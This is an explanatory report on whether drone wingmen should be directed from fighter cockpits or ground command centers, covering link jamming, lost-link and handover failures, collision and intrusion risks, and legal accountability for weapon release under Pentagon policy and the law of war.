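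The Fifth Fleet's headquarters moved to Tampa, Florida, about 12,000 kilometers from Bahrain. Light in a fiber-optic cable takes roughly 0.12 seconds to make the round trip. A drone's controllers could make the same move, and the added delay would have little effect on most directives. They would be safe from Iranian missiles but would depend completely on cables, satellites and the ground stations that connect them.

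China could threaten a larger area than Iran did. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*, members of the House Armed Services Committee wrote in May 2026 that Chinese long-range weapons would probably make it risky to launch CCAs from the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. A control post beside a runway there would face the same danger. The small laptop teams that the air force tried in April would be harder to find than a headquarters with large dishes, but their transmissions could also reveal their positions.

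The known attacks in the Gulf were on dishes and signals, and Iran is highly unlikely to have any jammers in space, according to The Space Review. China could attack satellites directly, since it destroyed one of its own in a 2007 test. A network like Starlink, which had more than 8,000 satellites by August 2025, is harder to shoot down than a few large satellites in geostationary orbit, but it still relies on ground stations.

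### A fighter cockpit as a ground station

In May 2026, General Atomics announced that a pilot in an F-35 on the ground had used low-orbit satellites to direct an MQ-20 Avenger in flight. Autonodyne, the Boston company that makes the tablet software, says the test took place earlier that spring at Edwards Air Force Base and that the flight lasted three and a half hours.

The pilot used a cockpit tablet to order maneuvers and change the drone's route. The orders went through the satellite network to the Avenger's software, which carried them out and sent back tracking data, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026). F-22 pilots had used the same tablet software, and Autonodyne says it had also worked from an F-16.

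Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* says a network of many low-orbit satellites should resist jamming better than older links. That is reasonable, because a terminal can often switch to a satellite in another part of the sky. But the companies didn't report any jamming in the test. They also didn't give the delay or the distance to the drone, so the two aircraft may have been close enough for a direct radio link. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) says it is unclear whether the F-35 later joined the drone in the air.

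The test is hard to classify as cockpit control or command-center control. A fighter pilot gave the orders from a fighter's seat, but the parked F-35 was in effect a small ground station. The pilot didn't have to fly, faced no enemy and could have given the same orders from a tent beside the runway. Most of the arguments for cockpit control, such as the pilot's view of the fight and a short direct link, didn't apply.

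If the equipment also works in the air, a pilot could direct a drone hundreds of miles beyond the horizon. The pilot would still know what the fighters were about to do, but the link would have the same weaknesses as a command center's, including its dependence on satellites and ground stations. A ground controller with a direct radio might have a link that is harder to jam than that pilot's. An air force therefore has to choose the type of link as well as where the controller sits, and it could give either controller both types.

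### What the air force should measure

Delay is the easiest part to measure. The drone, the relays and the controller's screen could stamp each message with the time from a shared clock. A drone that reports ten times a second would produce 36,000 measurements an hour, so a few flights would reveal the rare long delays as well as the usual ones. Testers should record the controller's reaction time separately, or they may mistake it for radio delay.

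Jamming needs a wider range of tests. Testers would fly the same mission using, in turn, a direct link from an F-22, a low-orbit satellite link and a geostationary satellite link. For each link, they would raise the jammer's power in steps until orders stopped arriving in time. The drone should also turn, descend and approach the jammer, because a link that works in level flight may fail when a wing blocks the antenna. Testers should also shut down a ground station without warning and time how long the controller takes to reach the drone by another route.

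To find out how much a pilot's transmissions expose the F-22 to detection, the air force could place receivers like an enemy's around the test range and record when they detect the aircraft. It would need to compare flights in which the pilot directs the drone with flights in which a ground controller does, and count any messages the pilot sends to keep that controller informed.

The results could favor different controllers for different missions. If enemy receivers can locate an F-22 by the orders it transmits, and satellite links survive the jamming, there is a good case for ground control even in the air battles that CSIS would leave to the pilot. If the jamming cuts the satellite links first, a nearby pilot may be the only person who can still direct the drone, and the air force would have to decide whether keeping that control is worth the risk of the fighter being detected.

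## What happens when control is lost or handed over

A drone wingman that loses its link, whether through jamming, distance or a broken antenna, falls back on instructions loaded before takeoff. If those instructions don't fit the situation, nobody can correct them until the link comes back, whereas a fighter pilot whose radio fails can work out what to do next.

### Four responses to a lost link

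Engineers can program the drone to continue its last order, circle where it is, fly home, or crash in a chosen place. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* lists returning to base and emergency landing among the automatic functions that many remotely controlled aircraft already have.

Carrying on with the last order suits a short interruption, such as the 22 seconds a jet would take to cross the area that one Russian Starlink jammer covers. After several minutes, the order may no longer make sense. Circling gives the controller time to reconnect, but it burns fuel and makes the drone an easy target. Flying home saves the aircraft, but it lets an enemy drive drones away just by jamming them. A deliberate crash keeps the drone away from towns and out of enemy hands, at a cost of up to $30 million.

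A plan can use these responses in turn. A drone on patrol might carry on for 30 seconds, circle for five minutes, and then fly home, or crash in an empty area if it can't land. The right times depend on the mission, so somebody has to set them for each flight and update them as the drone moves. The air force hasn't published the plans for its own drones.

Crews of older drones often got this wrong. In 2006, US border-patrol Predator Bs, the type the air force calls the Reaper, flew a looped lost-link route until the link returned or the fuel ran out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007). The board found that pilots didn't know where the aircraft would go first. One pilot had set the route's altitude at takeoff and never raised it when the aircraft moved to an area that required a higher one.

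Some drones didn't follow their plans after losing the link. The U.S. Air Force (2009) reported that a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost the link to its crew in April 2009 and crashed instead of returning to base. Another Predator disappeared in September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission, when its crew in Nevada lost the satellite link. Investigators never learned why the crew couldn't restore the link, and the Air Force still didn't know where the aircraft was more than a year later, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

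The U.S. Air Force had to shoot down one of its own Reapers in September 2009, after the crew lost control of it on a combat mission and it was about to leave Afghan airspace (U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*). The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan. After repeated attempts to regain control failed, an F-15E from Bagram Airfield destroyed it with a missile, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010) reported.

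Distant crews were flying all of these aircraft, so the cases can't show whether a nearby pilot would have kept the link. They do show that a pilot already flying with the drone could move closer, try again by direct radio and, at worst, shoot it down, while a command center would first have to find a fighter to send. The center could, however, warn other aircraft, clear a runway and try another relay, which a pilot in a fight has no time to do. On balance, the risk of losing the link favors control from the cockpit, partly because a fault in a satellite network could cut off all of a center's drones at once.

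### Russia shoots down its own drone

On October 5, 2024, a Russian fighter shot down an S-70, Russia's large stealth drone, near the Ukrainian city of Kostyantynivka. Video from the ground shows one jet firing on another at close range, and photographs of the wreckage leave no doubt that the downed aircraft was an S-70, according to TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024). The drone fell on Ukrainian-held land, along with parts of a glide bomb. Ukrainian forces first said that they had downed a Russian warplane, according to ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east*.

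The fighter was probably a Su-57, but Jennings's *Ukraine conflict* notes that the video doesn't prove it. Khomenko's *British Intelligence Labels Downing of Russia's "Okhotnik" Drone a Costly Military Blunder* reports that Britain's defense ministry concluded Russia had lost control of the drone and destroyed it to keep it from Ukraine. Unnamed Russian officials similarly said that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its escort shot it down for safety. Analysts suspected Ukrainian jamming, but neither government had confirmed a cause when the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* appeared.

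Nobody outside Russia knows who was controlling the S-70. A Ukrainian aviation expert told the BBC that the Su-57 may have been relaying signals from a ground base. A former senior US Air Force official thought Russia had sent the Su-57 after a stray drone, and that the two aircraft weren't working as a team (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*). Under either theory, the Su-57 pilot wasn't directing the drone when it went astray, so the case is poor evidence against cockpit control.

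The incident is better evidence for keeping a crewed fighter within reach of the drone, although that puts the fighter and its pilot at risk. Russia had only about 30 Su-57s, and the pilot who fired was within range of Ukrainian air defenses.

### A lost link after an attack is approved

Suppose an F-22 pilot approves a shot at what appears to be an enemy fighter, and the drone needs 20 more seconds to reach a good firing position. Ten seconds later the link fails. If the drone breaks off, the enemy learns that it can save its aircraft by jamming the link at the right moment, and that aircraft may then attack the F-22s. If the drone continues, the pilot can't cancel the attack, even after realizing that the target is friendly.

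The US Department of Defense's 2012 rules limited this choice but didn't settle it. If a drone lost communications, its weapon system couldn't choose and attack a target that an authorized person hadn't already selected. The drone in the example could therefore finish its attack on the approved target but couldn't look for another.

The policy that replaced those rules, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so has to end the attack or get further input from the operator. If the link is lost, it can't get that input, so it has to end the attack.

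Approvals could therefore come with a time limit and a boundary. For example, a pilot could permit a drone to fire at one aircraft within 30 seconds and inside a marked area. A longer limit makes jamming less useful to the enemy but gives a friendly jet more time to stray into danger. Two fighters flying toward each other can get 40 miles closer in two minutes, so a long approval could cover a very different situation from the one the pilot saw.

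Approvals that expire soon work best when the controller can renew them quickly, which favors a nearby pilot with a direct link. But a pilot dodging a missile may fail to renew an approval that a ground controller would have renewed.

The live shots so far provide little evidence about what happens when the link is lost. The target in the July 2026 YFQ-44A test was digital. Air Force Materiel Command's summary emphasizes that people kept oversight of the weapon's release, but it doesn't mention any attempt to cut the link after the approval and before the shot.

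### When the controller dies

Shooting down an F-22 may also leave the drones it controls with nobody in charge. The drones can't distinguish a dead pilot from a jammed link or a pilot keeping quiet to avoid detection. The fighter could send a short signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, so that a missing one would indicate trouble. But each heartbeat gives the enemy another chance to locate the fighter. Without heartbeats, the drones have to wait for a timer to run out, and a drone flying at 500 miles an hour covers about 42 miles in five minutes.

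The drones also need a list of who takes over if their leader is lost. Another F-22 pilot in the formation would know the plan and be within radio range, but would have to take on several more drones in the middle of the fight that just killed the leader, when even one drone may be too many. A battle manager or ground controller might be a better choice. Until one connects, the drones could do something simple, such as follow the surviving fighter.

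Ground controllers are less likely than pilots to die during the mission, and if one collapses, a colleague can take over. But a single missile could kill everyone in the room and cut off dozens of drones. A second site could take control if it had a current record of what each drone was doing. A center is therefore safer than a cockpit in this respect if it has a working backup, but otherwise it risks a much larger loss.

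### Two controllers with different orders

In the invented sortie, headquarters pulled a drone away to defend a tanker. If the F-22 pilot had simultaneously ordered it to keep patrolling, the drone would have received conflicting orders. The usual safeguard is to name one controller at a time and have the drone accept orders only from that controller.

Handing over control of a drone is hard when the link is unreliable. Suppose a ground controller tells a pilot, "You have the drone," and the pilot replies, "I have it." If the reply doesn't arrive, the ground controller can't tell whether the pilot took over. The ground controller could confirm each reply, but then the pilot wouldn't know whether the confirmation had arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and no number of extra messages solves it.

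The drone can limit the harm from a confused handover by keeping the authoritative record of who controls it. It would switch controllers only after the new one had accepted, then report the change to both. One of them might still be mistaken about who was in charge, but the drone would never obey both at once. Each order would also need a sequence number or timestamp, so that a late order from the old controller couldn't override a newer one.

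This protects the drone better than it protects the pilot. If jamming blocks the message that headquarters has taken over the drone, the F-22 pilot may fly toward the enemy expecting support from a drone that has already left.

Orders can also conflict when everyone has the proper authority. Headquarters might forbid flights over a town while the pilot marks a patrol area that includes it. The software needs rules for which order takes priority. For instance, limits from headquarters could always apply, with the controller giving orders within them.

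These conflicts come from sharing control of the drone, so neither the cockpit nor the command center is better at preventing them. They are a reason to keep one controller through the attack, as the Australians did in their missile test, rather than change controllers with the mission, as CSIS proposes.

### The Nogales crash

The best-documented handover failure took place inside one room and led to the crash of a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, at about 3:50 a.m. on April 25, 2006. The drone came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

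The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for a Border Patrol agent who worked the camera. Each had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. At the flying console, pushing the lever forward let fuel into the engine, and the middle position cut the fuel off. At the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators normally left it in the middle.

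When the pilot's console froze, he switched control to the camera console without following the checklist, which required pushing that console's lever forward first. Switching control cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

On battery power, the aircraft shut down its satellite link and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers where it was. The pilot could see that it was losing height but not why, and he couldn't tell whether the second console had frozen too. He sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route. Without engine power it couldn't stay on the route, and it glided below the reach of the ground antenna. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the second console was working and that a quick diagnosis should have let him restart the engine. A Coast Guard crew had done that in 2004, after a similar switch stopped the engine of a closely related drone.

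The board cited the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the room as part of the probable cause. The pilot had 519 hours on an older Predator without that lever but only 27 on the Predator B. The consoles had also frozen nine times in three months, twice on the day of the accident, and the staff had simply restarted them.

Two controllers can have different settings for the same drone wingman. For example, the outgoing controller may have told the drone to hold its fire while the incoming controller's tablet still shows it as free to attack. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed blocking any transfer when the two consoles' settings differed, but in combat a block could leave the drone with a controller who is about to fly out of range. Storing the settings on the drone and copying them to the new controller's screen would be safer.

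Control can also pass from one program to another, as it did between two companies' software on the YFQ-44A's February 2026 flight. That flight is encouraging evidence that the drone can change what is directing it, but it didn't test whether a person taking over would understand what the drone is doing.

Failed handovers are less of a risk with control from the ground, because a command center can keep control of the drone for the whole flight. A pilot in the air has to take control from whoever launched the drone and give it back for the landing. The invented sortie had three handovers. If one in 200 handovers failed, about 1.5 percent of such sorties would have a failure, or seven or eight a day for a fleet of 500 drones that each fly once a day.

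The Nogales crash also shows a weakness of controlling a drone from a single-seat cockpit. The board worried that one pilot might handle routine flying but not an emergency, and recommended having a backup pilot available. An F-22 pilot has no backup in the aircraft and can't leave the controls to read a checklist for the drone.

### Flying close to a crewed jet

In spring 2025 Col. Derek Brannon, who directed long-range planning for Marine Corps aviation, said the Marines still had a lot to learn about flying a drone beside an F-35 "and not hitting each other" (TWZ, *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*, 2025). Since then F-35s have flown in formation with both new American types of drone wingman. His warning still applies to combat, where a pilot may turn hard without notice.

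A drone can avoid other aircraft much more easily if they transmit their positions to it. In the US Air Force's mock dogfight between an AI-flown X-62A, a modified F-16, and a crewed F-16, the two jets exchanged data throughout, according to TWZ. An enemy won't send its position, and a friendly pilot who is keeping radio silence may not either. Most automatic collision-avoidance systems were also designed for controlled airspace, where pilots fly predictable routes.

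Military ranges have managed the risk by keeping aircraft apart. In 2022 the Navy allowed only one uncrewed aircraft at a time over its Atlantic Test Ranges, according to ASDNews' *Manned/Unmanned Teaming Made Safer With Naval Aviation's New* (2022). The Navy was developing Guardian, a ground-based system that detects nearby traffic, so that it could relax such limits. Guardian would help drones share a test range, but a ground-based system can't follow a formation deep into enemy airspace.

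The controller is too slow to prevent a collision at close range. If a drone 500 feet from a fighter drifts toward it at 50 miles an hour, they will collide in about seven seconds. A controller who takes 10 seconds to give an order can't prevent that from the cockpit or a command center, so the drone's software has to react. The pilot can also turn the fighter away, no matter who is controlling the drone. Cockpit control helps mainly because a pilot who plans to turn can move the drone first.

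The controller played no part in the only publicly known crash of either American type, that of a YFQ-42A on April 6, 2026. A joint review by the air force and the manufacturer found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity, the point where it balances, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). Such an error may make the autopilot raise or lower the nose too far. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody, and a company spokesman said safeguards had worked, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused*.

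A similar error beside a crewed fighter could kill the pilot. A drone's weight and balance change as it burns fuel and fires missiles, so testers need to check the corrected software throughout a flight, including just after it fires a missile.

Pilots will have to decide how close they are willing to fly to the drones. Lt. Cmdr. Mark Jbeily, a navy fighter instructor, compares trusting a drone to trusting a human wingman, whose training makes their behavior predictable. Like Jensen of the Experimental Operations Unit, he wants pilots to be able to debrief the drone (UAS Vision's *US Navy Fighter Pilots Need to Gain Trust in Pilotless Wingmen*). He says simulators can provide much of the practice, particularly since the drones may be hundreds of miles away and out of sight. But he thinks pilots also need live flights before they rely on the drones in combat.

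Pilots can also trust a drone too much. After fifty flights without trouble, a pilot may stop watching it, even though a fault that occurs once in a thousand flights would probably not have appeared yet.

### A false controller

A jammer can stop orders from reaching the drone, but an enemy who gets into the link could send new ones, such as an order to fly home or to patrol within range of enemy missiles. The 2023 policy requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to guard against interference by unauthorized parties.

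The basic defense is a secret key stored in the drone and in the controller's equipment. The equipment uses the key to calculate a code from each order, and the drone ignores an order whose code doesn't match. Numbering the orders lets the drone reject a real one that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

Codes can't protect a drone from someone who has a valid key. An enemy might recover one from a fighter's wreckage, steal a laptop from a forward airfield or recruit someone with legitimate access. A command center's network has more users and machines to break into than a fighter does, and a successful intruder might reach many drones. But the center's staff can look for strange orders and cancel a stolen key, as long as the drones can still receive the cancellation.

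An intruder who breaks into a direct link from the cockpit can reach fewer drones than one who breaks into a command center, but a busy pilot may not notice that a drone is following somebody else's order. The center is better at detecting such an intrusion. No public test shows whether limiting an intrusion or detecting it matters more.

### What the usual safeguards miss

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses |
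|---|---|---|
| Separation rules: a set distance or height between aircraft | Collisions in planned flight | Sudden turns, and aircraft whose reported positions are wrong |
| Geographic limits: lines the drone may not cross | Straying into a town's airspace or a neutral country | A drone that has lost its engine or doesn't know where it is |
| Independent collision avoidance: a separate system that steers away from danger | Some errors by the controller or mission software | Aircraft it can't detect, and faults in flight controls that it shares with the autopilot |
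| One named controller at a time | Obeying two people at once | A mistaken order from the right person, or any order from an intruder with that person's key |

These safeguards can also conflict. A collision-avoidance system may steer the drone across a geographic limit, or break off an attack because the missile's target is getting close. Designers have to decide which safeguard takes priority, and pilots have to know this before they fly with the drone.

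Geographic limits depend mainly on the aircraft still being able to fly. At Nogales, the Predator B had permission to operate in protected airspace between 14,000 and 16,000 feet. It glided below 14,000 feet with its transponder off, and the pilot didn't tell air traffic controllers that it had left the protected airspace.

### A test record for both seats

Any trial that compares control from the cockpit with control from a command center should also cause these failures on purpose. Testers would cut the link at random times, including just after a crew had approved a simulated shot. They would silence the controlling fighter without warning, send orders from two controllers at once, and start handovers with mismatched settings. A team of hackers would try to take over a drone, in some runs with a stolen key.

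For each failure, testers should record how long the drone went without a controller, how far it flew in that time and whether anybody noticed. For simulated shots, they should count the valid attacks the drone abandoned and the attacks it continued after the pilot tried to cancel them.

Testers need many trials to show that a failure is rare. If crews complete 3,000 handovers without a failure, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. At 20 handovers per flight, that would take 150 flights, and simulators could provide many more handovers. But handovers on a quiet test range may be easier than those in combat, so testers would have to include jamming and tired crews.

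Collisions should be far too rare to count this way, so testers could instead record the smallest distance between the drone and the fighter on each flight and how often either had to swerve. Repeated near misses would be reason to move the drones farther away, even without a collision.

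## Who answers for a weapon release

If a drone wingman fires at the wrong aircraft, one person will usually have approved the shot. Other people will have written the software, set its limits the night before, or directed the drone earlier in the flight. The controller's location affects what each of them could have known and who could have stopped the shot.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version in force in mid-2026 dates from January 2023. It was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original.

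Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has never clearly defined "appropriate". It also contains no general requirement for a person to approve each shot, although Lt. Col. Matthew Borger had cited a Pentagon directive as the source of the rule that an operator authorizes every weapon release.

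The policy distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A drone that always waits for approval is semi-autonomous and needs no special review. If the drone also has a mode in which it picks its own targets, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service, according to the Department of Defense.

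A supervised autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if it defends crewed aircraft or other drones by attacking "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. A drone that shot down a missile heading for an F-22 while the pilot only watched might qualify. It is debatable whether an enemy jet with a pilot inside counts as materiel, which matters for drone wingmen because defending crewed fighters is one of their jobs.

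The policy requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. With a drone wingman, those could be three people in three places, and the policy doesn't settle how to divide the blame among them.

Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision had turned a vague review process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to concerns that included accountability. Both judgments are reasonable, because a good procedure for approving a type of weapon doesn't establish who is responsible for one bad shot. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions still need an update because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

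A Senate committee tried to fill some of these gaps in June 2026 with a draft defense bill, which the rest of Congress could change. The bill would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, ways for operators to intervene, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require a fail-safe that allows manual control. Drone wingmen could have trouble meeting that requirement because their controllers have no stick, unless manual control of the weapons is enough.

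### The law of attack

The law of war applies to every controller, wherever they sit. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, sets out three duties:

- Distinction: attack only military targets, never civilians.
- Proportionality: don't attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

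The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but it accepts versions of these duties as binding.

Precaution is the legal duty that matters most in choosing who controls the drones. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, and they can include both the officer who planned the mission and the pilot who approved the shot. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the law requires less checking from a pilot with fifteen seconds than from a staff with ten minutes.

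This could give commanders an incentive to leave the decision to the busiest person, since that could lower the standard of checking. But commanders, too, have a duty to choose careful methods, which could reasonably include choosing a controller who has time to check, at least when the mission allows it.

When Britain ratified the treaty, it added the condition that the duty to cancel an attack binds only people who have the authority and practical ability to do so. On that reading, an officer who learns after handing over the drone that the attack should be cancelled isn't the one who must cancel it, but could still warn the new controller.

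Commanders also answer for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This rule, called command responsibility, is hard to apply to drones. Software can't commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake usually hasn't committed one either, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. A commander who keeps using software known to mistake airliners for bombers could still be directly at fault.

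Shooting down a friendly jet by mistake is usually a matter for military discipline, because the duty of distinction protects civilians, not an air force's own pilots.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Their review conference ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

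The parties instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument", and will decide afterward whether it should be binding. The United States favored voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the parties weakened the text overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions, after Russia reportedly objected to both.

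Support for binding rules is wide. The count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, includes countries that are only open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said it regretted the outcome and wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over force (ICRC, 2026).

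The talks on autonomous weapons may have little effect on the first American drone wingmen. The UN describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, and a drone that waits for a person's approval doesn't fit that description. A drone that fires unless somebody objects is harder to classify, because it can attack without anyone intervening. An air force that moved its pilots from approving shots to vetoing them could therefore bring its drones under any future rules.

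### One missile, three arrangements

Suppose a drone is guarding a tanker over the sea. Its radar finds a large aircraft flying toward the tanker, and its software puts the probability that it is an enemy bomber at 93 percent. Planners had set the threshold at 90 percent the night before, so the software recommends a shot. A person approves it, and the missile destroys a civilian cargo plane with a broken transponder.

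Several people had information that could have prevented the shot at the cargo plane. An engineer knew that the software sometimes confused this type of plane with a bomber, and a planner knew that the threshold was a guess, but they could have acted only before the flight. Somebody in the command center had the plane's flight plan and might have stopped the shot.

Under cockpit control, a tablet shows an F-22 pilot an aircraft marked as hostile and a request to fire. The pilot doesn't have the flight plan and has about twenty seconds to decide. If the F-22 is close enough, the pilot could fly over and look, but that would take minutes and could leave the tanker exposed if the aircraft is a bomber.

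Under command-center control, the controller sees the same label, but the flight plan is on a colleague's screen across the room. The controller might ask about the plan, or the colleague might mention it, but only if the colleague knows that a shot is pending. Nobody in the room can see the aircraft directly.

Now suppose a ground controller notices the aircraft, marks it as suspicious and hands control of the drone to the F-22 pilot, saying there is "a hostile to the north". The pilot assumes the controller has already checked. A minute later the controller finds the flight plan. The drone now accepts orders only from the pilot, so the controller has to reach the pilot by radio before the drone fires.

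| Arrangement | Who approves the shot | What that person lacks | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit control | F-22 pilot | The flight plan, and time to ask for it | The command center, if it is watching and can reach the pilot |
| Command-center control | Ground controller | A direct look at the aircraft | A colleague with the flight plan, a lawyer or a senior officer |
| Control changes hands | F-22 pilot who has just taken over | The reason for the word "hostile" | The first controller, but only through the pilot |

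The third arrangement is the most dangerous in this example, because each controller relies on a check that the other hasn't made. Something similar happened over northern Iraq in April 1994. Two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had been in contact with the helicopters but didn't warn the pilots. The Air Force court-martialed only one person, an officer on the AWACS, who was acquitted. It later barred several of those involved from flying duties.

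### One name in the cockpit

Supporters of cockpit control can argue that it makes responsibility clear. The pilot is present, holds engagement authority and can be identified, so investigators know whom to question first. A pilot who expects to answer for a shot also has a strong reason to refuse a doubtful one.

In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot, Maj. Harry Schmidt, saw gunfire on the ground near Kandahar, Afghanistan. A controller told him to hold fire. He declared that he was acting in self-defense and dropped a bomb on Canadian soldiers who were training, killing four. In 2004 the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay.

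Investigators could establish what Schmidt had heard and when, because the aircraft had recorded his radio calls. But his lawyers argued that nobody had told the pilots about the Canadian exercise. If so, somebody on the ground had also failed, though Schmidt took most of the public blame.

The case against cockpit control is that a fighter pilot directing a drone may have only seconds to judge a label that other people's software produced from data the pilot can't inspect. CSIS points out that stress and fear make that judgment harder. If the label is wrong, the pilot is still on record as having approved the release, while the engineer and the planner are harder to identify and easier to excuse.

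The pilot's role may also shrink. Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, expect software to develop the options in a fighter cockpit while a crew member supervises and can veto them. They think "in the loop" approval suits well-staffed places with less time pressure. Both are retired French air force officers who worked for Airbus, which wants to build such systems, but their prediction fits the workload figures from the simulations and calculations described earlier. The prediction also weakens the argument that control from the cockpit makes responsibility clear, because a pilot who fails to veto a shot in five seconds has made a much smaller decision than one who chose the target.

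### A room full of people

A command center can give a controller legal advice, a second opinion and good records. Some checks happen before takeoff, when the center draws up its target list. If a drone bombs the wrong bridge, investigators can find out who put the bridge on the list and who approved it.

This works much better for bridges than for aircraft. Nobody can put an enemy fighter on a target list the day before, and a lawyer can't review a shot that has to happen within twenty seconds. In air combat, the lawyer mainly helps write the rules beforehand, and a pilot can follow those rules too.

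The records of a strike can be very good. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general, Lt. Gen. Sami Said, reviewed the video and found that a child was visible about two minutes before the strike. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects. But he found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

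Critics of command-center control can point to that outcome. When many people each make a small mistake, investigators can explain what happened without finding anyone whose mistake was serious enough to punish. The controller relied on the analysts, the analysts relied on earlier intelligence, and the commander relied on all of them.

A large staff doesn't guarantee good checking either. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The officers in its control room believed the aircraft was descending toward them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. The navy's investigation attributed the error largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, and nobody was disciplined.

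These cases don't prove that the military punishes people in cockpits but not people in control rooms. After an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 people, some of them on the ground. None faced criminal charges. Whether someone is punished depends on what they did and how much the military wants to punish, as well as on where they sat. But the Kabul and *Vincennes* cases are fair evidence that giving a decision to a room full of people doesn't ensure that one of them will answer for it.

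### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even a good investigation may find nobody whom it would be fair to blame for harm a machine causes. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it. If a machine learns from experience, neither its makers nor its operator can fully predict what it will do.

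Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and he rejected three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and they can't control what it learns. The commander ordered its use, but didn't choose the target if the weapon really chooses its own. The machine can't be responsible, because punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

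One reply is that commanders routinely take responsibility for risks they can't predict in detail. An officer who fires artillery doesn't know where each shell will land, but still answers for firing it near a village. In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke made a related proposal to share responsibility among the people who set the conditions for a weapon's use, including senior commanders and political leaders.

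The artillery comparison works if the commander knows roughly how often the weapon fails. Gunners have tables that show how widely their shells scatter. The air force has published no similar figures for how often a drone's software mistakes one kind of aircraft for another. Until commanders have such figures, they can reasonably say they didn't know what risk they were taking, but they can also reasonably be blamed for using the weapon anyway.

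Sparrow's argument also applies less to a drone that waits for approval, since a person has chosen to attack that target. But the approval closes the responsibility gap only if that person could have refused and had enough information and time to see that the software was wrong. Otherwise, the approval records who authorized the attack but adds little human judgment to the decision.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish named the danger that the nearest human operator will take the blame for an accident, even if the operator had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

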